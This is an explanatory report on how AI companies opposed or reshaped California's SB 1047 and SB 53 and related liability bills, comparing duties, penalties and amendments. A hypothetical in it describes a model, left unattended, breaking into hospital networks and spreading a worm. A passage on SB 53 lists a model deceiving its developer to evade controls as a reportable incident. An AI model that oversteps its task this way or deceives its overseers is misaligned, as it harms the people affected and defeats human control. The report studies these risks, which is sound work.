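# Industry opposition to AI liability legislation in the United States

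## What liability, transparency and accountability mean in these bills

AI companies and their trade associations have tried to defeat or reshape US bills that would hold the developers of the most powerful AI models responsible for severe harm. The first large contest was over SB 1047, a safety bill that California's legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. California, New York and Illinois have since approved more moderate bills aimed at the same companies, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of such laws up to June 2026 by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The companies have often argued that the law should require them to disclose their safety practices but should not add liability, compulsory audits or bans on release.

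These bills cover only a handful of companies. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto, applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). Its heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. It is concerned with single incidents, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion worth of property. Other bills use different thresholds and names for such an event, but this report uses "catastrophic harm" for all of them.

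### The law that already applies

*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that even without these bills, AI companies already have considerable exposure under tort law, the mostly judge-made rules that require people who wrongfully harm others to compensate them. The default rule is negligence, under which anyone who fails to take reasonable care, and so injures someone they could have foreseen putting at risk, owes damages even if the two have no contract. California's Civil Code also contains this rule, making people responsible for injuries that come from their want of "ordinary care or skill" (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 316 (Krell)*, 2025). To decide whether care was reasonable, judges and juries look at precedent, expert opinion and what the rest of the industry does. Breaking a safety statute counts heavily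 against a defendant, and obeying one helps but is not normally a complete defense.

Under strict liability, a defendant pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts apply this rule to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, and are slow to add to it. Makers of defective products also face a version of strict liability, though van der Merwe and colleagues describe product law as a mixture that is stricter in some states than in others. Courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, many courts have historically held that it does not. But in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal district court treated a chatbot as a product for claims about its design, while dismissing parts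 of the claim that rested on what the chatbot expressed.

It is still uncertain how far these rules apply to general-purpose models. Plaintiffs are asking courts to decide this in chatbot lawsuits, including three against OpenAI that the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced in October 2026. In a Florida case over a mass shooting, covered in Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn. As of August 2026, none of the health-related AI suits that the Congressional Research Service reviewed had produced a finding on the merits.

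### One accident, followed through the law

Suppose a large California developer spends $400 million on computing to train a model. During testing, its researchers watch the model write a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. In its published safety plan, the company promised that after such a result it would have outside experts test the safeguards before release. The company skips the test to meet a launch date but states in its release report that the test took place. Four months later, a customer tells the model to earn money online and leaves it running unattended. The model breaks into hospital networks in search of payment data, and its worm shuts down their computers. Sixty patients are seriously injured, and the damage comes to $1.2 billion.

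The duty to publish comes first, before anything has gone wrong, and it falls on the company itself. Under SB 53 a large developer must post a safety framework, which is its plan for finding and reducing catastrophic risks. With each new model it must also post a report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders took part. At this stage nobody has to prove anything or pay anyone. The duty produces a record that customers, researchers and state lawyers can read. In this case the record is false, and publishing it does not by itself reveal that.

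In an outside audit, an independent body examines either a company's compliance with its obligations or the behaviour of the model itself. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to hire an auditor every year from 2026 to check their compliance, and to give that auditor access to unredacted files. An auditor who asked for the record of the outside test would have found that none existed, and the state attorney general could have obtained the full report. But a yearly audit could easily come after a model's release, the auditor would have had no power to block the release, and the patients would have got nothing from the audit.

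SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. To block a release, the attorney general could have asked a judge for an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. This is pre-harm enforcement, meaning the state acts before an accident happens, so its lawyers would have had to prove the risk from test results and expert evidence. They would also have needed to learn of the risk in time. Developers would have had up to 30 days after release to file their first statement of compliance, so the warning would probably have had to come from an employee, whom the bill would have protected against retaliation.

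The attorney general can also sue for a civil penalty, which a company pays to the state for breaking a statute. The false report breaches SB 53 from the day the company publishes it, though in this case nobody investigates until the accident. State lawyers must show that the company made a materially false statement about following its framework, or that it did not follow the framework. They do not have to show that the missing test would have saved the hospitals. The company has a defence to the false-statement claim if it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds, but it could hardly argue that on these facts. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or $2 million for two violations.

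Under SB 1047, the penalty for a first violation could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or $40 million in this example. The money would have gone into a state law-enforcement fund. The attorney general could also have sought damages, but the bill's enforcement section has no rule on who would have received them.

Tort suits, which patients and hospitals bring themselves after the harm, are the route that pays victims directly. The plaintiffs must prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it breached that duty, that the breach caused their injuries and that injuries of this kind were foreseeable. The company's own tests help them considerably, because its researchers had seen the worm. Causation is harder to prove, because the hospitals must trace the attack to this model and the company will blame the customer. If the customer had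 been a criminal trying to shut the hospitals down, courts today would tend to excuse the developer only if it could not have foreseen the misuse. But van der Merwe and colleagues note that states have split over the same question for gun makers and could split again over AI. A final judgment can take years, sometimes decades. Most viable claims settle first, and victims cannot collect more than the company has.

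The company might also argue that the model acted on its own. AB 316, a 2025 California bill, was written to rule out that defence, but it would not change the plaintiff's burden of proof. Committee staff knew of no defendant who had used the defence successfully.

### Penalties for false statements and penalties for unsafe conduct

SB 53 and SB 1047 both put the attorney general in charge of penalties, but they differ in more than severity. A change to the example shows this. Suppose the company's plan never promised an outside test, its report admits that none took place, and everything else happens as before.

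The company has probably not violated SB 53, which required it to describe its approach to outside assessment and to follow its own plan. It did both. The attorney general would still have had a case under SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care and to hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk, whatever their plans contained. SB 53 is in this sense a transparency law. It penalizes missing documents, unreported incidents, false statements and unkept plans, but does not set how safe a model must be.

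The two kinds of law overlap somewhat in practice. The state can enforce the framework a company publishes under SB 53, so a company with a demanding framework takes on a much heavier duty than one with a vague framework. A plaintiff could also cite a breach in a tort suit, if a court decided that the legislature meant SB 53 to protect people against the kind of injury the plaintiff suffered.

### Adding to tort law, leaving it alone or taking some away

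Tort law applies by default, so developers can be sued even under a bill with no provision for lawsuits. Legislators who want to go further can create a private right of action, which lets injured people sue under the statute itself. According to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, Rhode Island's S0358 would do this on terms close to strict liability, making developers liable for injuries to non-users if the model's conduct would count as negligent or intentional in a human. The proposed federal AI LEAD Act also includes a private right of action. Under that act, according to the law firm Leake & Andersson's commentary *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, developers could be liable for a dangerously defective system even if they had taken "all possible care".

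SB 53 has no private right of action for its publication duties, though employees can sue a company that punishes them for reporting dangers. The California Legislature wrote that the bill's new duties add to existing law and do not limit any rights or remedies under it. SB 1047 had nearly the same clause.

A liability shield, or safe harbor, instead protects a company from lawsuits if it meets stated conditions. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) calls ordinary tort liability the stick and a safe harbor the carrot, with immunity as the reward for measures such as audits and disclosure. Shields can also be partial. Under SB 813, another California bill from 2025, a developer whose model was certified by an approved private body would have had a presumption against liability that a plaintiff could try to rebut.

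Congress can eliminate entire categories of state-law claims through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. The wording of the federal statute determines which claims are blocked. The Congressional Research Service describes lawsuits over insurers' use of AI to deny insurance claims. Two federal courts held that the Medicare statute blocked the plaintiffs' claims under state consumer-protection law but did not block others, such as breach of contract. Another court, applying a different federal statute to a private insurer, allowed similar consumer-protection claims to proceed.

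### How a bill changes on its way to signature

A bill keeps its number while its contents change, so a statement that a company opposed SB 53 means little without a date. In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is its author, and the outside groups that promote it are its sponsors. Policy committees hold hearings and amend the text, and their staff write analyses that list supporters and opponents. The full house then votes, and the other house repeats these steps. If the second house changes the bill, the first must vote again to accept the changes. Under Proposition 54, which voters passed in 2016, the legislature may not pass a bill until its text has been online for 72 hours, as the California Globe explains. The governor then signs or vetoes the bill.

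Amendments added an audit clause to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final text, by CSIS's account. The clause would have required large developers to hire an auditor every year from 2030, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show. The Senate accepted the amended bill by 29 votes to 8 on September 13, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on September 29. Amendments can also tighten a bill. A California Assembly committee proposed that audits under SB 1047 begin in 2028, but the version that reached Newsom had them beginning in 2026.

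In New York, the governor can agree to sign a bill in exchange for changes, called chapter amendments, that the legislature enacts afterwards. The law in force may therefore differ from the bill that both houses passed.

Companies and advocacy groups state their positions on bills in letters. "Support if amended" means the writer will back the bill once its author makes certain changes. "Oppose unless amended" means the writer opposes the bill until then. Both letters may request the same changes, but committees may record them differently. Under the rules in the California Senate's *Position Letters*, one committee treats the first as no position and lists the second as opposition. The California Senate Human Services Committee leaves both out of its analyses. A company that negotiated hard over a bill's text can therefore be missing from the official list of positions.

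### Who takes part

The main developers in these debates include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Trade associations such as TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Chamber of Progress lobby alongside them. TechNet and the California Chamber were the only listed opponents of AB 316, which they feared could exclude evidence about causation and the fault of others. Supporters included the Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents trial lawyers for injured people. Safety groups often sponsor the bills. A California Assembly committee analysis (2025) lists Encode Justice and the Secure AI Project as sponsors of SB 53, along with Economic Security California Action. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047. Governors, here mainly Newsom and New York's Kathy Hochul, can bargain by threatening a veto.

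Companies hold the position "transparency rather than liability" in weaker and stronger forms. The mildest is support for disclosure duties, with tort law left as it stands. Anthropic backed SB 53, which takes this approach, and offered legislators its own disclosure framework. A stronger form adds that officials should not be able to penalise a developer for poor safety practice before harm occurs. The strongest is that developers who publish a safety plan should gain protection from lawsuits, which is the main trade in Illinois's SB 3444. Some industry groups, including the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed even the disclosure duties in SB 53. Several companies have also changed their position from one bill to the next.

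## California's SB 1047: a duty of care for developers, amended and then vetoed

The dispute over liability for frontier developers began with SB 1047, which Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. Its sponsors were Economic Security California Action, Encode Justice and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. The state Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May. Wiener amended it heavily in August, so Meta's June letter concerned a stricter text than the one OpenAI opposed on August 21. The Assembly passed the amended bill 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate accepted the changes 30 to 9 the next day, according to a reference entry on the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

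### What developers would have had to do

The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. It had no revenue test. The California Legislature listed four kinds of catastrophic harm:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
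- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it
- "other grave harms" of comparable severity

The text put no number on "mass casualties". It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

Before training a model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity protections, the ability to shut the model down and a written "safety and security protocol". The developer could choose what went into the protocol, but its precautions, if they worked as planned, had to satisfy a duty to take reasonable care not to produce a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. The protocol also had to describe the tests and the conditions for a shutdown in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it.

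A "full shutdown" meant stopping training and every copy of the model under the developer's control. The duty did not cover copies that other people had downloaded, and California Assembly committee staff stressed in June that open-source models would not contain a kill switch.

Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause catastrophic harm and keep records that would let others repeat the tests. After release, it would have had to report any safety incident, such as the theft of the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs), to the attorney general within 72 hours. These duties were in addition to the yearly audits and the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. The bill would also have required cloud companies to identify any customer buying enough computing to train a covered model.

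The June version would also have created a regulator, the Frontier Model Division, to review developers' yearly certifications, accredit auditors, charge fees and advise the attorney general on possible violations. The August amendments removed the division and gave its main tasks to the existing Government Operations Agency. They also expanded the Board of Frontier Models from five members to nine. The board would have had to approve the agency's regulations and guidance.

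In the June version of the bill, the maximum penalty for a first violation was 10 per cent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor. The final text counted only computing costs, and the state could collect a penalty only if the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. According to the committee's summary, the June version also provided for damages "to persons aggrieved", a phrase missing from the final text. Developers could not use contracts to shift their liability to customers, and judges could disregard corporate structures that a company had set up to avoid paying.

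### Anthropic's counterproposal

Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly Appropriations Committee in a July 23 "support if amended" letter that it would support the bill only if the committee made all the changes it requested. Its main objection was to pre-harm enforcement. The state could have sued a company for large penalties because the company's framework fell short of an official standard, before anyone had been hurt and before anyone knew what a good standard was.

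Anthropic proposed requiring developers to publish a framework, but letting them decide what it contained. The state could act before any harm occurred if a company had no framework, did not follow the one it had or lied about it, or if there was an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, a developer would share liability if its framework fell short of best practice and had materially contributed to the catastrophe, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic called this "deterrence" and wanted the bill to focus on "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes".

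Anthropic was therefore arguing for liability that it would itself have faced, so not all developers opposed liability. But the liability it supported depended on fault, and a developer with a sound framework would have had a good defense. Anthropic described the bill as mostly a way of "strengthening and clarifying existing tort law". In return, the state would have given up most of its power to act early.

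The Nation (2024) reported that Wiener liked the "bulk" of the proposals but was reluctant to give up pre-harm enforcement. The amendments followed on August 15. Nathan Calvin listed them for the Center for AI Safety's political arm in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The table below compares Anthropic's requests with the text the legislature passed. In the table, "fine-tuning" means further training of an existing model.

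| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | The bill as passed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before harm, act only on a missing or neglected framework, false statements about it, or imminent catastrophic risk | Civil penalties only for harm or an imminent threat, but court orders available for any violation | Partly granted |
| Make the framework's quality a factor in judging reasonable care | One of four listed factors | Granted |
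| Abolish the Frontier Model Division and leave the Government Operations Agency only the power to raise the size threshold | No division, but the agency also issues safety guidance and binding audit rules | Partly granted |
| Drop uniform public pricing for models and computing | No pricing rule | Granted |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Checks remain | Refused |
| Protect whistleblowers only when they report false statements or breaches of the framework | Protection also covers reports of unreasonable risk where nobody has broken a law | Refused |
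| Take contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Contractors remain, but can use the developer's internal reporting process | Partly granted |
| Expect less precise and reproducible test plans | Specific tests on record before release instead of before training, still in replicable detail | Partly granted |
| Make sure outsiders can test a model before the required tests are complete | Pre-use duties do not apply to reasonable evaluation | Granted |
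| Remove perjury and criminal penalties | No perjury clause or new criminal liability | Granted |
| Exclude military and intelligence operations from the harms, and drop the catch-all category | No such exclusion, and the catch-all remains | Refused |
| Publish a redacted framework instead of filing documents with the state | Publication, plus copies and yearly statements to the attorney general | Partly granted |
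| Count a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10 per cent of the original cost, whichever is greater | A $10 million threshold without the 10 per cent test | Partly granted |
| Replace deletion of a model with highly secure storage | No mention of either remedy | Partly granted |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | 72 hours | Refused |

The legislature thus granted four requests, partly granted seven and refused four. The requests vary widely in importance, but the count fits Anthropic's own assessment that the new bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". The legislature limited penalties for lying about a safety framework more than Anthropic had asked. Anthropic would have let the state penalise a company for such a lie before any harm occurred. Under the final text, a lie that had caused no harm and posed no imminent threat carried no civil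 penalty of its own, though the attorney general could still seek a court order. The 15-day deadline that Anthropic had unsuccessfully requested appeared a year later in SB 53 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

In a second letter, sent to Newsom by chief executive Dario Amodei on August 21, Anthropic (2024) judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was "not certain of this" and did not ask him to sign the bill. It still disliked the attorney general's power to seek injunctions before harm occurred. It also worried that auditors would have to measure compliance with terms as open-ended as "reasonable care", under rules from a state agency.

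In the same letter, Anthropic argued against relying on disclosure alone. If the law only made companies publish their plans, it wrote, they could adopt very weak ones and face "only the very soft incentive of public disapproval". It also wanted "harder incentives", and suggested stronger liability for catastrophes, private regulators or rules on insurance. When it endorsed SB 53 the following year, Anthropic complained of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". In August 2024 it had called the mandatory frameworks "flexible policies" whose details were up to the company.

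Some supporters of regulation thought Wiener had conceded too much. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, wrote in Tech Policy Press' *California SB 1047 Watchdog or Lapdog* that the tech lobby had "de-fanged" the bill. A researcher at a top AI company told The Nation that safety colleagues there were "annoyed" with Anthropic's July letter.

### The companies that opposed it

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on August 21. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that weapons risks are national security matters for federal agencies, that state rules would form a patchwork, and that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. He thought states should keep to narrower subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California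 AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Wiener was nearly right, since Kwon mentioned the safety frameworks, the board and the attorney general's role only to say that the federal government should handle such matters. The letter contains no argument about liability.

In a five-page letter in June, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, had objected to "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", since nobody had yet agreed on benchmarks for the tests the bill required (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*). According to the newsletter *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024), Sherman also argued that the bill would make developers liable for scenarios they were not equipped to prevent. Meta gives away its Llama models for others to modify, so the risk of such liability mattered more to it than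 to a company that keeps its models on its own servers.

In a letter quoted in CalMatters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024), Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". The startup incubator Y Combinator and more than 130 founders warned that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener disputed this, since the perjury clause behind the claim punished lying to the state about a model. The August amendments removed the clause. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) expected the bill to hinder investment and weaken America's lead. Some California Democrats in Congress also opposed it, and on August 19 the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) welcomed the amendments but still saw "substantial problems" with how the bill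 worked.

### Should the state wait for harm?

Anthropic's case for waiting rested largely on its experience with one of these frameworks, its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which it called the first in the industry. Its leaders spent months drafting it and found "many ambiguities" when they first applied it to a product launch. Anthropic argued that a state agency with no experience of building such models would probably do worse and could lock the industry into bad practices. The threat of liability would instead leave the choice of precautions to the people who know the technology best. Companies that thought the danger imaginary could skip the precautions, but they would risk being held liable if they were wrong.

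Wiener answered at hearings that "we don't know who will run these companies in a year or five years" or what profit pressures they will face. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned from OpenAI, told CalMatters that companies should not be trusted to follow their own procedures. He alleged that in 2022 Microsoft gave a few thousand users in India an early OpenAI model without the required approval, and thought that SB 1047 would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly.

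It is also difficult to deter the very largest harms with lawsuits. If a developer is worth $5 billion, a judgment for $100 billion threatens it no more than a judgment for $10 billion, and neither can undo deaths. Anthropic's plan partly accounted for this, since it would still have let the state step in when a catastrophe was imminent.

By late August the two sides were much closer than their slogans suggest. The bill no longer allowed penalties without harm or an imminent threat, and the remaining disagreement was mainly about audits and injunctions. Calvin pointed out that California courts grant an injunction only when a wrongful act threatens irreparable injury, so the attorney general would have faced a high bar. Anthropic still saw "a vector for overreach". Its worry about inexpert agencies carries less weight here, since a judge would have made the decision, using the same standard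 of reasonable care that Anthropic was content to see judges apply after a disaster. But the judge's task would have been harder before a disaster, because the court would have had to predict whether precautions would fail instead of examining which one had.

It is also unclear how much the bill would have helped victims sue. Its list of factors for judging reasonable care applied to the bill's own duty, which the attorney general would have enforced. Victims would still have had to sue under ordinary tort law and cite the bill in those suits.

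### Should the law govern models or their uses?

The trade associations thought no amendment could have saved the bill, because it regulated the wrong thing. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), sent to legislators after the August changes, likened the bill to making manufacturers of powerful engines guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous car with one, and holding them "automatically liable" if somebody did. NetChoice (2024), a tech trade association, and seven other groups wrote to Newsom that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse". They wanted laws that punish the people who misuse AI. They also called the harms the bill targeted "entirely theoretical", since nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties.

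The bill that passed would have required developers to take reasonable care, and would have made them responsible only for harm that their model had caused or "materially enabled". Calvin explained that a developer would not have been liable if an attacker could have done the same damage just as easily without the model. The engine comparison does not describe this version, because developers did not have to guarantee anything and liability was not automatic. It fits the June text somewhat better, because that version required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk.

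Anthropic distinguished AI developers from laptop manufacturers. It argued that courts rightly don't hold a manufacturer liable when a terrorist uses its laptop to plan an attack, because the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent this. AI developers, however, can in principle train a model to refuse, so Anthropic concluded that they have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice argued more bluntly that the bill held AI companies to the standards that apply to nearly every other product, and that "liability is alien to tech".

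Punishing only the misuser has two further weaknesses. A lawsuit will hardly deter someone ready to commit mass murder, and that person could not pay for the damage. In the bill's third category of harm, where a model acts with little supervision, there may be no user who intended harm.

The objection is much stronger for open models. Once a company has released a model's weights, it cannot watch what people do with them or take them back. SB 1047 nevertheless required the company's framework to deal with later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. Meta would have had to judge, before release, how strangers might modify Llama. The Chamber asked whether it could ever be reasonable to release a model if a third party might still cause a catastrophe with it. The bill allowed release so long as the risk was not "unreasonable", but no court had yet said what that means for an AI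 model. Meta called these "disproportionate obligations on model developers". Government Technology reported that Calvin thought it fair for a company that imposes such a severe risk on the public "without good justification" to answer for the consequences.

Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that if SB 1047 passed, foreign open models would overtake American ones within a year. Three of the six best open models already came from China, according to a ranking method he had helped devise, so American models faced foreign competition with or without the bill.

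The two sides disagreed less about the facts than the word "theoretical" implies. Anthropic accepted in July that AI systems were mostly not yet capable of catastrophic harm, but it expected serious misuse to become possible in perhaps one to three years and doubted that Congress would act in time.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his message to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) mainly objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so, and that the law could therefore give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a model was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. It would have applied stringent standards to even "the most basic functions" of a large model.

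Newsom objected that the bill covered both too little and too much, as the Chamber had in its floor alert. A law based on the risk of each use could address both objections, and Newsom leaned towards the trade groups' view that the law should focus on uses. But the size test came back in SB 53, with the same computing threshold.

Newsom sided with Wiener on other points. In his veto message, he agreed that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and called for safety protocols and "severe consequences for bad actors". He said that a California-only approach might well be warranted, but asked that it be based on evidence about what AI systems can do and how they are developing. The message contained no objection to liability, audits or the attorney general's power to act before harm occurred, which Wiener and the companies had argued over at length.

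"We are not going anywhere," Wiener replied in a statement the California State Senate published. Newsom convened a working group of academics and other experts to recommend policy for frontier models, and Wiener based SB 53 on its report.

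## California's SB 53: a law built on disclosure

When SB 53 reached the California Assembly in 2025, it was a modest bill on a public computing cluster and whistleblower protection. The Senate had passed it 37 to 0. On July 9, Wiener announced in a press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, that he was turning it into a disclosure law for the largest developers, based on the advice of the governor's working group.

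SB 53 does not include SB 1047's duty to take reasonable care. The Legislature mentioned care only in the bill's opening findings, where it wrote that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". SB 1047 would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down. A July amendment to SB 53 would have required them to disclose whether they could, but the signed law requires neither the ability nor the disclosure.

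### What the working group recommended

The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. In June the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended an approach known as "trust but verify". The state would trust developers to choose their own precautions, because they know the technology best. In return, developers would have to show the evidence behind those choices for others to check. The group pointed to the tobacco industry, which had concealed what it knew about smoking and lung cancer.

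Four recommendations shaped the bill:

- Developers should disclose the risks they find, what they do about them and the results of tests before release.
- People with no commercial ties to a developer should also evaluate its models.
- Developers should have to report serious incidents, and users should be able to.
- Whistleblower protection could extend to dangers that break no law, such as a company releasing a model without following its own safety policy.

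The group also gave companies a reason to accept outside checks. A developer that could show it followed best practice might face less liability than it would under "the uncertainties of purely reactive litigation".

It warned against using company size to decide whom to regulate. Small firms such as China's DeepSeek can build influential and potentially risky models, while a revenue test might cover large companies that are only experimenting with AI. It recommended using computing thresholds, if at all, as a simple first filter. SB 53 nevertheless combines a computing threshold with a revenue test.

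### What the signed law requires

A large developer's safety framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the company considers a model dangerous, the precautions it then takes, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using models inside the company. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. It may black out trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

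Under SB 53, each company chooses its own thresholds and precautions, and a court enforcing the law would compare the company's conduct with the company's own framework. Brookings, a think tank, therefore overstated the law's standard of catastrophic risk when it described it as a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate.

In the report due with each new model, a frontier developer below the revenue threshold need only give basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments. Either may put the information in a "system card" or "model card", the technical document many companies already publish with a new model.

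Some of the most dangerous uses of a model may come before its release, when only the developer's staff have access. For this period, the law requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

All frontier developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the same office:

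- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that leads to death or injury
- catastrophic harm that has actually happened
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public can submit reports too. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the office will publish only anonymized totals and summaries, starting in 2027.

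The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger to the public even if the company has broken no law. If one of them sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Other employees still have California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. An engineer outside the safety team would therefore be protected when reporting that the company had ignored its framework, which SB 53 makes illegal, but would have weaker protection when reporting a danger that the framework failed to address.

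SB 53 bans every frontier developer from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but its civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that lied about such a risk would break the law without facing a civil penalty under it.

### What the legislature cut between July and September

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) sets out the July text, including amendments that strengthened it. In a second analysis, for a hearing on September 11, the committee listed the provisions removed since then and wrote that the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns". The table compares the July text, as the committee proposed to amend it, with the law Newsom signed.

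| Subject | July 2025 text | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue test for the main duties | Above $100 million | Above $500 million, with lighter duties for smaller frontier developers |
| Safety framework | "Specific detail", including how far outsiders could reproduce the assessments | A description of the developer's approach |
| Report at release | Results of assessments, reasons for releasing the model, limits placed on outside testers | Summaries of assessments and results, and how far outsiders took part |
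| Risks from internal use | Published assessments | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Reportable incidents | Any theft of weights; loss of control that damages property; a model first reaching one of the developer's own danger thresholds | Theft or loss of control only if it causes death or injury; no report for reaching a threshold |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees, contractors, freelancers, unpaid advisers and board members | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
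| False statements | Banned | Banned, except for reasonable statements in good faith |
| Changing which developers the law covers | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| Highest possible penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

The last row, which follows the committee's summary, is accurate only for the worst offenders. The July version of the bill reserved its $10 million maximum for a developer that had knowingly broken the law in a way that endangered life or risked a catastrophe, and had done so before. A first violation of that kind carried up to $1 million. The maximum was $100,000 for a knowing violation that endangered nobody and $10,000 for an unknowing one, with 30 days to correct a first mistake. The signed law has a single maximum of $1 million, requires courts to consider severity and allows no time for corrections.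 The maximum penalty is therefore a tenth of what it was for the worst repeat offenders, though penalties for minor violations could be higher. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's yearly revenue.

The audit clause lasted less than two months. The auditor would have checked whether a developer had substantially followed its own plan, listed any passages too unclear to judge, and sent the attorney general a summary. In its July analysis, the committee supported the audit by arguing that a teacher would not let students grade their own exams. It also acknowledged a concern that commenters on the working group's draft had raised in March, that AI auditing was an immature field without agreed standards or reliable access to models. That is a fair description of 2025, but a weak argument against a duty that would have begun in 2030, a date the committee had chosen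 to give the market time to grow.

The change on internal use also removed a disclosure that would have given the public new information. In July, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that no major developer published risk assessments of models it used only internally. Most of what the final text still required companies to publish resembled documents that the leading companies already produced.

### Anthropic endorses the bill, and OpenAI proposes another route

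Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, three days after the amendments that made most of these cuts. It would have preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one. It mainly argued that as models became more powerful, competition could give developers "growing incentives to dial back" their safety and disclosure programs, and that a legal duty would stop any of them from gaining an advantage by doing so. It also pointed out that the bill would formalize what it, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft already did in some form.

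Anthropic also listed improvements for later. It worried that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models, wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and precautions, and thought regulators should be able to update the rules. It still endorsed a version that was weaker on the last two points than the July text, which had required "specific detail" and let the attorney general redefine who was covered.

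Its position had changed since 2024, when it offered to accept liability for catastrophes and warned that companies could adopt very weak plans if public disapproval were the only consequence. The endorsement does not mention liability. SB 53 only partly addresses that warning, since it penalizes a company for breaking its plan but not for writing a weak one.

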